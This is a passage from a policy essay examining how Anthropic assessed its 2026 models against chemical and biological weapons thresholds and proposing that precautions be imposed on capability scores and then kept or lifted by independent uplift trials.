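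By 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can substitute for the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected users, and the same underlying model with more safeguards to the public as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the first threshold, but it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and said it would do so "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". Its reasons included high benchmark scores, experts' assessments and the fact that it had not ruled out CB-1 for weaker models. Anthropic had made such an assumption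 for Opus 4 in 2025, but as an exception.

Anthropic also says it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has the safeguards to keep the risk low, because the answer then matters less. This saves effort but gives the company less reason to run a trial that might show the safeguards are unnecessary. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too.

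Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but did not reach it, mainly because of the model's weaknesses. It was weak at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious errors. In one exercise, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic called its conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

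The strongest evidence in the other direction came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked for 16 hours with an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalists' teams produced better strategies than all three specialists' teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge. But with six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure what the model added. With no control group for comparison, graders guessed that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

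A model can give specialists large uplift without being able to replace them, and so without reaching CB-2. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that the definition used to focus on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification, but under the old wording it would have been much harder to argue that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2.

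Despite this finding, Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters that restrict advanced biological research and pass blocked requests to an Opus model. It also set up a programme to give vetted users full access. To release the model sooner, Anthropic made the filters broad rather than precise, and promised to make them more accurate later. Ordinary biologists faced wider restrictions than in 2025 because of a threshold that Anthropic said the model had not reached. In September, Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for the next version, again judging with "some uncertainty" that the model was below CB-2.

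### Precautions first, then a trial

One compromise is to impose precautions as soon as a model gets a high capability score, then keep or lift them depending on the results of a later uplift trial. Imposing them would require only evidence that the model might be dangerous. The developer would then have to show that they are unnecessary, which seems reasonable because it has the money and the unrestricted model needed for a trial, and outside critics usually have neither. But someone else should run the trial, since the developer would profit from a finding of little uplift.

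A precaution should be lifted only if the whole confidence interval for uplift falls below a limit set in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues require this before a developer can claim safety. A result that isn't statistically significant should not be enough, because a developer could then remove its safeguards by running a study with very few participants. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, Active Site's result would leave the precaution in place, because its interval extends to 2.62.

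The number of people needed in each group to show that a model's effect is below the limit is roughly:

n ≈ (a + b)² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂] ÷ [ln(limit ÷ true ratio)]²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and a and b are 1.645 and 0.842, as in the earlier calculation for Active Site. If 6.6% of people succeed without the model and the model makes no difference, a trial needs about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. If the model helps slightly, with a true ratio of 1.3, each group needs about 830. Lifting a precaution would therefore require a large trial even when the model is nearly harmless.

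The result would also apply only to the people and the threat in the trial. A trial with novices could justify removing the filters meant to stop novices, but not those meant to stop experts. For new kinds of weapon, where no realistic trial is possible, the second stage can't work as intended, so the decision would still depend on expert judgement. If both groups succeeded often, the trial could justify lifting the precaution on the model, but someone would need to warn the government.

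Timing is a bigger problem, because a model will often have been replaced before a year-long trial can justify lifting its precautions. The result would be more useful if developers also used it to adjust the score that triggers precautions. For example, if a large trial found that a model scoring 56% on the virology test gave novices little help, developers could set a higher trigger for later models. They would have to recheck the trigger periodically, because two models with the same score may not be equally useful to a person in a laboratory.

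The two kinds of error harm different people. An unnecessary precaution burdens researchers a little every day, and some of them may move to open-weight models that have no safeguards. A missing precaution usually does no harm, but could very occasionally contribute to a catastrophe. Either error can do enough harm to justify a good trial. If unnecessary safeguards cost $1 billion a year, a $6 million trial would pay for itself if it led to their removal three days sooner.

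The evidence a company needs should therefore depend on how burdensome the precaution is and whether the company can reverse the decision. Monitoring, protecting the weights from theft and narrow filters are light enough burdens to adopt based on a capability score alone. Blocking a large part of biology is a heavier burden, so a developer that does this should have to gather evidence of uplift while the restriction is in force. Nobody can reverse the publication of a highly capable model's weights, so the developer should wait for the trial before publishing them.

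An automatic expiry date for precautions would be a mistake, because a developer could escape them by never running the trial. But if precautions last indefinitely, the researchers burdened by them have no way to end them. Developers could instead pay an outside body to run trials on a fixed schedule, such as the six-month one Righetti proposed, so neither side could benefit from delay.
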